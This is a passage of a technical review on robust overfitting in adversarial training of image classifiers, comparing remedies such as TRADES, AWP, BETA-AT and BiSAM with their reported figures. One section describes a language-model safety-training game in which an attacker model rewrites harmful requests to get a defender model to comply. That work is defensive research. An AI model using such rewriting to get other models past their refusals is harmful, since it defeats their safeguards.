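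To show that networks can memorise training data under adversarial training, Dong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images, which is possible only by memorisation. (PGD training failed to converge, apparently because its gradients were unstable.) With the real labels, robust overfitting disappeared when the perturbation budget was small, as expected if large perturbations make the labels inappropriate. Mostly the same training images were also hard for two networks trained from different random seeds, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty comes from the images rather than from a particular network.

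Their remedy keeps a running average $\hat p_i$ of the network's predicted probabilities for each training image and penalises departures from it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} \Big\{ \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\eta), y_i) + w\,\big\|p_\theta(x_i+\eta) - \hat p_i\big\|_2^2 \Big\}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the list of predicted probabilities and w sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.90 points to 0.97 and raised the best accuracy from 47.74% to 50.59%. The attacker maximises the same objective that the defender minimises, so the game is zero-sum. The penalty is never negative, so with base-2 logarithms the objective is still an upper bound on the classification error. Robey and colleagues' objection therefore applies in full, even though the penalty removes most of the overfitting.

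In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained some networks without the images whose adversarial loss was small and others without those whose loss was large. They concluded that the small-loss images cause the overfitting. Discarding these images shrinks the training set, so their method, MLCAT, keeps them and raises their loss to a set minimum. In the ResNet-18 runs in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, a version of MLCAT left 20% of the training images with a loss below 0.5 at epoch 200, half the share under ordinary training.

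The hard-image and easy-image accounts overlap, because a hard image also has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Both remedies work by stopping the network from becoming very confident on its training images.

### Sharp minima, smoothing and more data

Other researchers look at the network's weights. A network is in a sharp region if small changes to its weights raise the loss a lot, and several groups have observed that adversarially trained networks move into sharper regions as they overfit. Wu, Xia and Wang proposed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in 2020 to prevent this. Besides attacking the image, AWP moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so training favours weights that still do well after small changes. Sharpness may be only a symptom of overfitting, and Wang and colleagues remark that the cause of sharpness is itself unclear.

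Chen and colleagues (2021) smoothed the labels by replacing hard labels with another network's predictions, and smoothed the weights by averaging them over training. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) combined weight averaging with stronger data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. They used techniques such as CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another.

Wang and colleagues trained the same small residual network with many of these methods and evaluated each result with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The table includes their own method, ReBAT.

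| Training method | Best (%) | Last (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51 | 42.31 | 5.20 |
| Weight averaging alone | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 |
| Running average of predictions (Dong) | 50.12 | 49.09 | 1.03 |
| Smoothed labels and weights (Chen) | 49.82 | 49.37 | 0.45 |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation (Yu) | 50.70 | 50.32 | 0.38 |
| AWP (Wu) | 50.09 | 49.85 | 0.24 |
| Weight averaging with CutMix (Rebuffi) | 49.67 | 49.59 | 0.08 |
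| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | −0.09 |

Six methods reduce the drop in robust accuracy to about a point or less, and none of them uses an attacker that maximizes the margin. They also raise the best robust accuracy by 2 to 4 points over PGD training, which BETA-AT did not do with ten steps. So, contrary to Robey and colleagues' description, these methods improve adversarial training as well as reducing robust overfitting.

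If smoother labels, perturbed weights and pasted patches all remove the drop, then the success of any remedy, including BETA-AT, is poor evidence for its inventor's theory of what causes the drop.

Weight averaging alone raises peak robust accuracy but does not reduce overfitting. CutMix seems to be what reduces it on the small network. A wide residual network trained with both still lost 1.51 points, from 55.11% to 53.60%, so a result on a ResNet-18 may not carry over to a larger model.

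### An unbalanced game

Wang and colleagues offer the explanation most relevant to BETA-AT, because it is also about the game between attacker and defender. They argue that the two sides are evenly matched while the learning rate is high, but that a lower rate lets the defender fit finer detail and overpower the attacker on the training images by memorising what the attacker adds.

Suppose an attacker alters a training image of a dog by adding a faint pattern that the network associates with cats, and the network classifies it as a cat. After the learning rate falls, the network memorises the altered image as a dog and wrongly learns that the cat pattern means "dog". An attacker who later wants to make the network classify a test image of a cat as a dog can use a pattern already typical of cats, which is easier to find than a new one.

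The experiments fit this explanation quite well. Wang and colleagues collected altered training images that fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. The network classified most of them correctly when the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% when it hadn't. The theory also makes the unusual prediction that if the network mistakes dogs for cats in training before the cut, it will mistake more cats for dogs in testing after it. The correlation between these two kinds of error rose steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one.

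They then varied the strength of the training attack, from no attack to 25 steps with a budget of 20/255. Overfitting grew as the attack got stronger, peaked at a budget of about 10/255, and then declined. In another experiment they strengthened the attack only after the learning rate fell, raising the budget from 8/255 to 10, 12 or 16/255 and adding steps in proportion. This also suppressed overfitting, but the 16/255 budget reduced robustness. ReBAT instead restrains the network being trained, by cutting the learning rate less and keeping the network's predictions close to those of a weight-averaged copy.

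A stronger attacker that still maximises cross-entropy can therefore reduce robust overfitting. This suggests a rival explanation for BETA-AT, that its nine searches help because they make the attack stronger and harder to memorise, whatever the objective. However, Wang and colleagues strengthened the attack mainly through a larger budget, while BETA-AT keeps the budget at 8/255. Searching more thoroughly within the same budget may not have the same effect.

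### Work since 2025

Researchers have recently proposed more explanations for robust overfitting but have not settled on one. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) traces it to changes in how the network uses features that several classes share. The paper also confirms that robust overfitting is much milder at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at 8/255.

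*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies a different game, in which the attacker may shift the whole data distribution by a limited amount instead of perturbing each image within a fixed distance. Training for this game also produces robust overfitting, so a more general attacker is evidently not enough to prevent it. The paper attributes the overfitting mainly to statistical error, the difference between the training sample and the distribution it came from, and modifies the training objective to protect against that error.

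*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed individual test images from the best checkpoint to the last. Those that lost their robustness were still classified correctly without an attack. The network had kept the features it needed to recognise them but had lost its safety margin around them, which the paper attributes to memorised noise in the training images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) surveys the field and mentions learned smoothing, harmful subsets of adversarial examples, limits on what networks can express, and the stability and dynamics of training, but not the attacker's surrogate loss.

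Most of these accounts attribute robust overfitting to the network fitting its training images too closely in some way, which is what overfitting ordinarily means. Under these accounts, the surrogate loss could also contribute, but it would explain little of the effect.

### Experiments that would decide

Nobody appears to have published an independent run of BETA-AT. Robey's thesis repeats the claim that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting, based on the original experiments. Mianjy and Arora's work on a reflected loss is the most closely related, but it concentrates on two-class problems, where cross-entropy is already aligned with classification error. A few experiments requiring fairly little compute could test the claim about what causes robust overfitting.

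The test that takes the least compute requires no training. One would take the last checkpoint of a PGD-trained network and attack its training images with PGD and with BETA or, preferably, AutoAttack. If misalignment causes robust overfitting, the margin attack should succeed on many training images where PGD failed, and on more of them at the last checkpoint than at the best. If both attacks fail on nearly all of them, the network has learned to resist attacks on its training images, but this robustness does not generalise.

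A two-class problem would isolate the effect of the surrogate more cleanly, since cross-entropy and the margin then have the same maximisers. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so merging the labels would give a two-class problem with all 50,000 training images. If PGD training still overfits, misalignment can't be the reason. The absence of overfitting would be harder to interpret, because telling animals from vehicles may be too easy. Cats against dogs would be harder, but that pair has only 10,000 training images, and a smaller training set itself encourages overfitting.

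Existing results offer a weak version of this test. The room for misalignment grows with the number of classes, so one might expect the drop to grow too. In Wang and colleagues' runs with PGD training and the same small network, the drop under AutoAttack was 5.20 points on CIFAR-10, 5.04 on CIFAR-100 and 3.10 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. As a share of the best accuracy, the drop was 11%, 20% and 18%. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

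Separating the effect of the objective from that of the computation requires two more training runs. The first uses ordinary ten-step PGD but maximises the largest negative margin instead of cross-entropy, which takes the same amount of computation as standard adversarial training. The second keeps cross-entropy but matches BETA's computation by using the 90 steps or nine restarts suggested earlier. If the drop disappears only in the first run, the change of objective explains it, and if it disappears only in the second, the stronger attack does. If the drop persists in both, the next explanations to test would be BETA's separate searches for each target class and its adaptive optimiser.

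All of these runs need several random seeds, AutoAttack at both checkpoints, and a baseline that reaches the usual 52% or 53% under ten-step PGD. They should also be long enough to reveal a late drop in robust accuracy. When Wang and colleagues extended training to 500 epochs, the AutoAttack accuracy of ReBAT with CutMix rose from 50.22% at epoch 200 to 51.32% at the end. A method that has eliminated robust overfitting should at least maintain its robust accuracy over a run of that length.

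## How researchers received and reused the argument

Robey and colleagues presented the argument in a talk at AdvML-Frontiers, a workshop on adversarial machine learning at the 2023 ICML conference, where their paper won the best paper award (EPFL, *Best paper award for LIONS @ AdvML-Frontiers'23*, 2023). They presented the work as a poster at ICLR the next year. Robey also made it a chapter of his doctoral thesis, which he posted as a preprint in September 2025.

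EPFL also published an article for general readers, *Enhancing AI robustness for more secure and reliable systems* (Mitchell, 2023), which quotes Cevher as saying that the group had found a flaw in "the textbook way to train machine learning models". The article lists video filtering, self-driving cars and surveillance as applications. Mitchell credits the method with a continuously adapting attack and a more realistic attacker, but PGD training also recomputes its attack after every update, and BETA searches within the same 8/255 budget as PGD. Mitchell also promises much greater reliability, whereas the paper claims only comparable robustness when early stopping selects the checkpoint.

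### Reviewers' objections

Robey and colleagues had earlier submitted the paper to NeurIPS, and *A message to the AC* contains their draft replies to the reviewers. The draft quotes four technical objections still relevant to the published version.

One reviewer pointed out that Proposition 1 assumes an exact maximiser, which nobody can compute for a deep network. Robey and colleagues agreed, but replied that nobody can maximise cross-entropy exactly either. They listed five well-known training methods, including PGD training, TRADES and MART, none of which has a proof that its attack finds the maximum. In their view, the proposition identifies the problem an attacker should try to solve but does not guarantee that an algorithm will solve it.

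The draft also contains a better answer, which is that the margin formulation always ranks an adversarial example above a harmless perturbation. This holds for any two perturbations, even if neither is a maximiser, because the largest negative margin is positive for an adversarial example and negative for a harmless perturbation. So even if every search stops early, an attacker who compares the results by margin will never choose a harmless perturbation over an adversarial example.

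Reviewers also objected that the training experiments used one dataset and one small network. According to the draft, the papers on TRADES, MART and a third method, DALE, had similarly narrow experiments. This defence is reasonable for a new training method but weaker for a claim about the cause of robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues had measured on four datasets. The draft also raises the question of whether there is any reason to doubt that the result would hold for larger models. One reason is that weight averaging with CutMix worked less well on a larger model.

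Robey and colleagues conceded that BETA-AT would scale badly to datasets with many classes, because its computation grows with the number of classes. They left faster versions to future work and noted that PGD training had also been slow until other researchers sped it up.

The fourth objection was that there was no proof that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting. The draft's reply is that the claim is purely empirical. But elsewhere the draft argues that the surrogate loss must cause overfitting, on the mistaken premise that BETA-AT changes only the attacker's objective. The published paper states this conclusion more cautiously.

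The paper's Example 1, with its two outputs A and B, began as a reply to a reviewer who thought "fundamentally flawed" was an exaggeration. In the draft, output B gives the correct class the higher score, so it isn't an adversarial example, but the published version corrects this.

The draft also reports that BETA was more than 4.5 times faster than targeted APGD. The two attacks compute the same number of gradients when each runs for 30 steps, so this can't be a comparison at equal computation. The draft doesn't give the number of steps. If targeted APGD ran for its usual 100, it would compute about 3.3 times as many gradients as BETA does in 30, which would explain only part of the gap.

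### BETA-AT and the leading training recipes

Robey and colleagues didn't try to compete with the most robust models. According to the draft, all top ten methods on RobustBench used TRADES. Top entries also tend to combine large networks, extra or generated training images and other refinements. When one reviewer suggested adding BETA to such methods, Robey and colleagues replied that this was beyond the paper's scope because they wanted to compare formulations without other aids.

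Robey and colleagues offer no evidence on whether BETA would still help in a training recipe that already suppresses robust overfitting by other means. It might not, because BETA-AT's main benefit is a stable last checkpoint, which such a recipe may already provide. A useful experiment would replace only the attack in such a recipe with BETA and compare the result with the original attack, given the same amount of computation.

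### BiSAM: the same argument about weights

The clearest reuse of the argument is in ordinary, non-adversarial training. *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (Xie, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) applies it to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. Latorre and Cevher co-wrote both this paper and the BETA paper.

SAM steers the weights away from sharp regions, because networks in flat ones often do better on new data. It resembles adversarial weight perturbation but leaves the images alone. If L is the average cross-entropy on the training images and v is a perturbation of the weights with length at most ρ, SAM's problem is

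$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \; L(\theta + v)$$

SAM approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient step of length ρ. It then computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and uses it to update the original weights, so each update requires two gradient computations.

This is a zero-sum game with a surrogate loss, and Xie and colleagues object to it for the same reason that Robey and colleagues object to adversarial training. They illustrate the objection with the same outputs, A and B. Their remedy also begins with a two-level problem in which the weights are chosen to minimise cross-entropy.

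The perturbation then needs an objective that gradient methods can maximise. Xie and colleagues construct one in two steps. They choose a smooth function φ that never exceeds 1 for positive inputs or 0 for other inputs. The largest value of φ over an image's negative margins is then a lower bound on the classification error. To avoid a separate perturbation for each class, they replace this maximum with a log-sum-exp:

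$$Q(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac1\mu \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\mu\,\phi(M_\theta(x_i,\,y_i)_j)}$$

Here n is the number of training images, and μ has the same role as in SBETA-AT. The average classification error is at least Q(θ) − log(K)/μ. This inequality is in the correct direction, unlike the one printed for SBETA-AT.

The resulting method, BiSAM, solves

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta + v^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\star \in \arg\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} Q(\theta + v)$$

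Xie and colleagues tried two versions of φ, tanh(αx), where α is a constant, and 1 − log(1 + (e − 1)e^{−x}), which they recommend. The slope of the second approaches zero only for large positive margins, where the network is already wrong. The slope of tanh also approaches zero for large negative margins, so images that the network classifies confidently and correctly could provide little signal for the perturbation.

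Like SAM, BiSAM takes one gradient step on Q to find v*, so its computation doesn't grow with the number of classes as BETA-AT's does. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 9% to 60% longer than with SAM, depending on the network. Xie and colleagues blame PyTorch's slow log-sum-exp function for the extra time.

### Which misalignment BiSAM corrects

Xie and colleagues show that a lower bound selects output B, the one with the mistake, but they calculate this with the maximum of tanh over the classes, before smoothing. With ten classes and the μ and α they used on CIFAR-10, the smoothed objective is still higher for output A. The recommended version gives 2.24 for A and 0.71 for B, and the tanh version gives 0.22 for A and 0.07 for B.

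Smoothing causes this by adding up contributions from all the wrong classes, and BiSAM lacks the separate searches that prevent it in SBETA-AT. A large enough μ would make BiSAM choose output B, but Xie and colleagues used μ = 1 for the recommended version on CIFAR-10. The slack in the lower bound, log(K)/μ, is then 2.30, while the classification error can't exceed 1.

BiSAM probably helps for a different reason. An attack on inputs can choose a new perturbation for each image, but a weight perturbation affects every image at once. Cross-entropy keeps rising on an image that the network already gets wrong, so SAM can spend its perturbation on making old mistakes worse. BiSAM's objective levels off on such images. The table shows the slope of each objective when only one wrong class matters, using the recommended φ with μ = 1:

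| Negative margin | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of BiSAM's objective |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (clearly right) | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 5 (clearly wrong) | 0.99 | 0.008 |

Suppose there are two classes, two training images and a perturbation consisting of a single number v between −1 and 1. The first image has a negative margin of 0.5v − 0.4 and the second has 3 − v. Without a perturbation, the network classifies the first image correctly and the second incorrectly. At v = 1 it gets both wrong. At v = −1 it gets only the second wrong, but by more than at v = 1. SAM maximises the total cross-entropy, which is 2.87 at v = 1 and 4.36 at v = −1, so it prefers v = −1, where the network makes fewer mistakes. BiSAM maximises a different objective, which totals 1.89 at v = 1 and 1.71 at v = −1, so it prefers v = 1. A gradient step from v = 0 also moves towards −1 under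 SAM and towards 1 under BiSAM.

In SAM, this misalignment occurs even with two classes, whereas an input attack that maximizes cross-entropy is misaligned only with three or more. The case for giving the two players different objectives is therefore stronger for SAM than for adversarial training, though not for the reason that outputs A and B illustrate.

While training a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues also counted the images that the network classified correctly before the weight perturbation and wrongly after it. BiSAM's perturbations caused more of these mistakes than SAM's.

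### BiSAM's gains

Xie and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with six runs of each method. They gave ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) twice as many epochs because it computes half as many gradients per update. The table shows average test accuracy in percent, without any attack. The ImageNet row covers one network with three runs.

| Dataset | SGD | SAM | BiSAM, recommended φ | BiSAM, tanh |
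|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.48 | 95.78 | 95.88 | 95.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.93 | 78.52 | 78.78 | 78.79 |
| ImageNet | not run | 75.83 | 75.96 | 76.02 |

The recommended version of BiSAM beat SAM on all five networks on both CIFAR datasets, by 0.02 to 0.19 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 to 0.38 on CIFAR-100. Xie and colleagues report the average gains as 33.3% and 44.1%, but these percentages are relative to SAM's own gain over SGD.

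Based on the variation between runs, BiSAM's average gain over SAM is about 2.4 standard errors on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, so it is probably real, though small. On ImageNet it is only about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. BiSAM also had a small advantage in tuning. Xie and colleagues selected μ and α, two settings SAM doesn't have, on CIFAR-10 validation images and used other values of μ for some later tasks. But they used a value of ρ originally tuned for SAM.

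The method also combines with other variants of SAM. It raised the average accuracy of Adaptive SAM on CIFAR-10 from 96.07% to 96.14%, and that of Efficient SAM from 95.56% to 95.71%. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on photographs of pets, accuracy rose from 93.66% to 94.15%, a gain of about one standard deviation between runs.

The BiSAM paper claims a consistent improvement over SAM in all experiments, but one of its tables contains an exception. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels replaced at random, SAM reached 89.03% accuracy, compared with 88.71% and 88.86% for the two versions of BiSAM. With 80% replaced, BiSAM's recommended version reached 50.00% and SAM 44.68%, though SAM's result varied by 4 points between runs.

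BiSAM leaves a theoretical gap like the one in the BETA paper. Foret and colleagues' generalisation bound for SAM also holds for the classification error, which gives a reason to solve the original minimax problem. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has related BiSAM's solution to a solution of that problem. They also didn't test whether BiSAM makes networks more resistant to adversarial examples. Its results therefore support the general idea of separate objectives but are not evidence about BETA-AT or robust overfitting.

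### Attackers with their own goals

In the BETA paper, the attacker and defender still have opposed real goals, and the game is non-zero-sum only because they optimize different smooth objectives. Other researchers have dropped the zero-sum assumption because a real attacker may want something more specific than just any mistake by the model.

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, give the attacker a table of payoffs u(y, ŷ), one for each combination of correct class y and predicted class ŷ. Someone who tampers with road signs might gain from turning "stop" into "yield" but not from confusing two signs that forbid a turn. The attacker picks the allowed perturbation with the highest payoff:

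$$\eta_u \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} u\big(y,\; \arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\eta)_i\big)$$

The defender rarely knows these payoffs exactly, so it trains the classifier against the worst attacker whose payoffs fall within a plausible set. If the set contains all possible payoffs, this is ordinary adversarial training. With a smaller set, the classifier has fewer kinds of attacker to withstand and can be more accurate on unaltered images.

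Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. A "semantic" attacker gains only when the model mistakes one animal for another or one vehicle for another, and an "anti-semantic" attacker gains only when the model mistakes an animal for a vehicle or the reverse. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Unaltered images | Semantic attacker | Anti-semantic attacker | Any mistake counts |
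|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Against semantic attackers | 78.9 | 52.5 | not given | 40.7 |
| Against anti-semantic attackers | 85.1 | not given | 73.4 | 33.4 |

Training against the anti-semantic attacker gains 6.0 points against that attacker and 5.3 on unaltered images, but loses 12.1 against an attacker trying to cause any mistake. Training against the semantic attacker gains less because ordinary attacks already mostly stay within a category. The approach therefore depends on knowing the attacker's goal.

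On road signs, most of the apparent advantage of training against the semantic attacker came from the training settings. This training appeared to do better on every measure, scoring 64.9% against that attacker compared with 55.4% for adversarial training, but the two networks used different batch sizes. With the same batch size, its score fell to 57.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 3.3 points lower than with adversarial training.

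Ehrenberg and colleagues take their idea from strategic classification, which studies people, such as loan applicants, who alter their own data to get a better decision. They cite earlier work by Robey on a different kind of robustness but not the BETA paper, so they probably reached their formulation independently. Their approach would combine well with BETA, which already searches for each wrong class separately and could skip the classes that the attacker doesn't want. For a picture of a dog and an anti-semantic attacker, BETA would need four searches instead of nine.

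### Separate rewards for language models

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to safety training for language models. An attacker model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and a defender model answers the rewritten version. The defender should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information.

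In a zero-sum game, the attacker would gain from any bad answer, so it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps nor deflects. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender poorly protected against real attacks. They instead reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A judge model compares pairs of answers to decide which is better for each player. A rewritten request loses if it changes the original meaning and the competing rewrite doesn't.

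This resembles BETA's switch from cross-entropy to the margin of a single class, since both replace a vague measure of damage with a specific target. But a defender that produces gibberish has really failed, whereas an image can have high cross-entropy and still be classified correctly, which is only a defect of the surrogate. Their argument is about which goal to choose and doesn't depend on surrogate losses.

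They present their method as an alternative to Self-RedTeam, an earlier zero-sum method in which one model plays both roles. They report that their method made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model safer without making it less useful. A comparison with Self-RedTeam can't isolate the effect of the new rewards, because Self-RedTeam also differs in sharing weights between the players and scoring each answer by itself instead of comparing pairs.

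### Failure within a zero-sum game

Adversarial training can also fail in a zero-sum game because of how the players take turns. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a zero-sum game in which the players alternate, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier and a simple model of data with robust and non-robust features. Yet the game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

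The objective θη from Cevher's lecture shows how both can be true. The defender chooses θ to lower the objective and the attacker chooses η to raise it, each between −1 and 1. If θ is 0.5, the attacker's best reply is η = 1, and the defender's best reply to that is θ = −1. The attacker then switches to η = −1, the defender switches to θ = 1, and the cycle repeats forever, so the players never reach the only equilibrium, θ = η = 0.

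Robey and colleagues propose changing what the attacker maximises, whereas Balcan and colleagues trace the problem to how the attacker and defender take turns, which BETA-AT leaves unchanged. With two classes, the new objective doesn't alter the responses of an attacker that maximises exactly, so it can't stop a cycle caused by the turn-taking.
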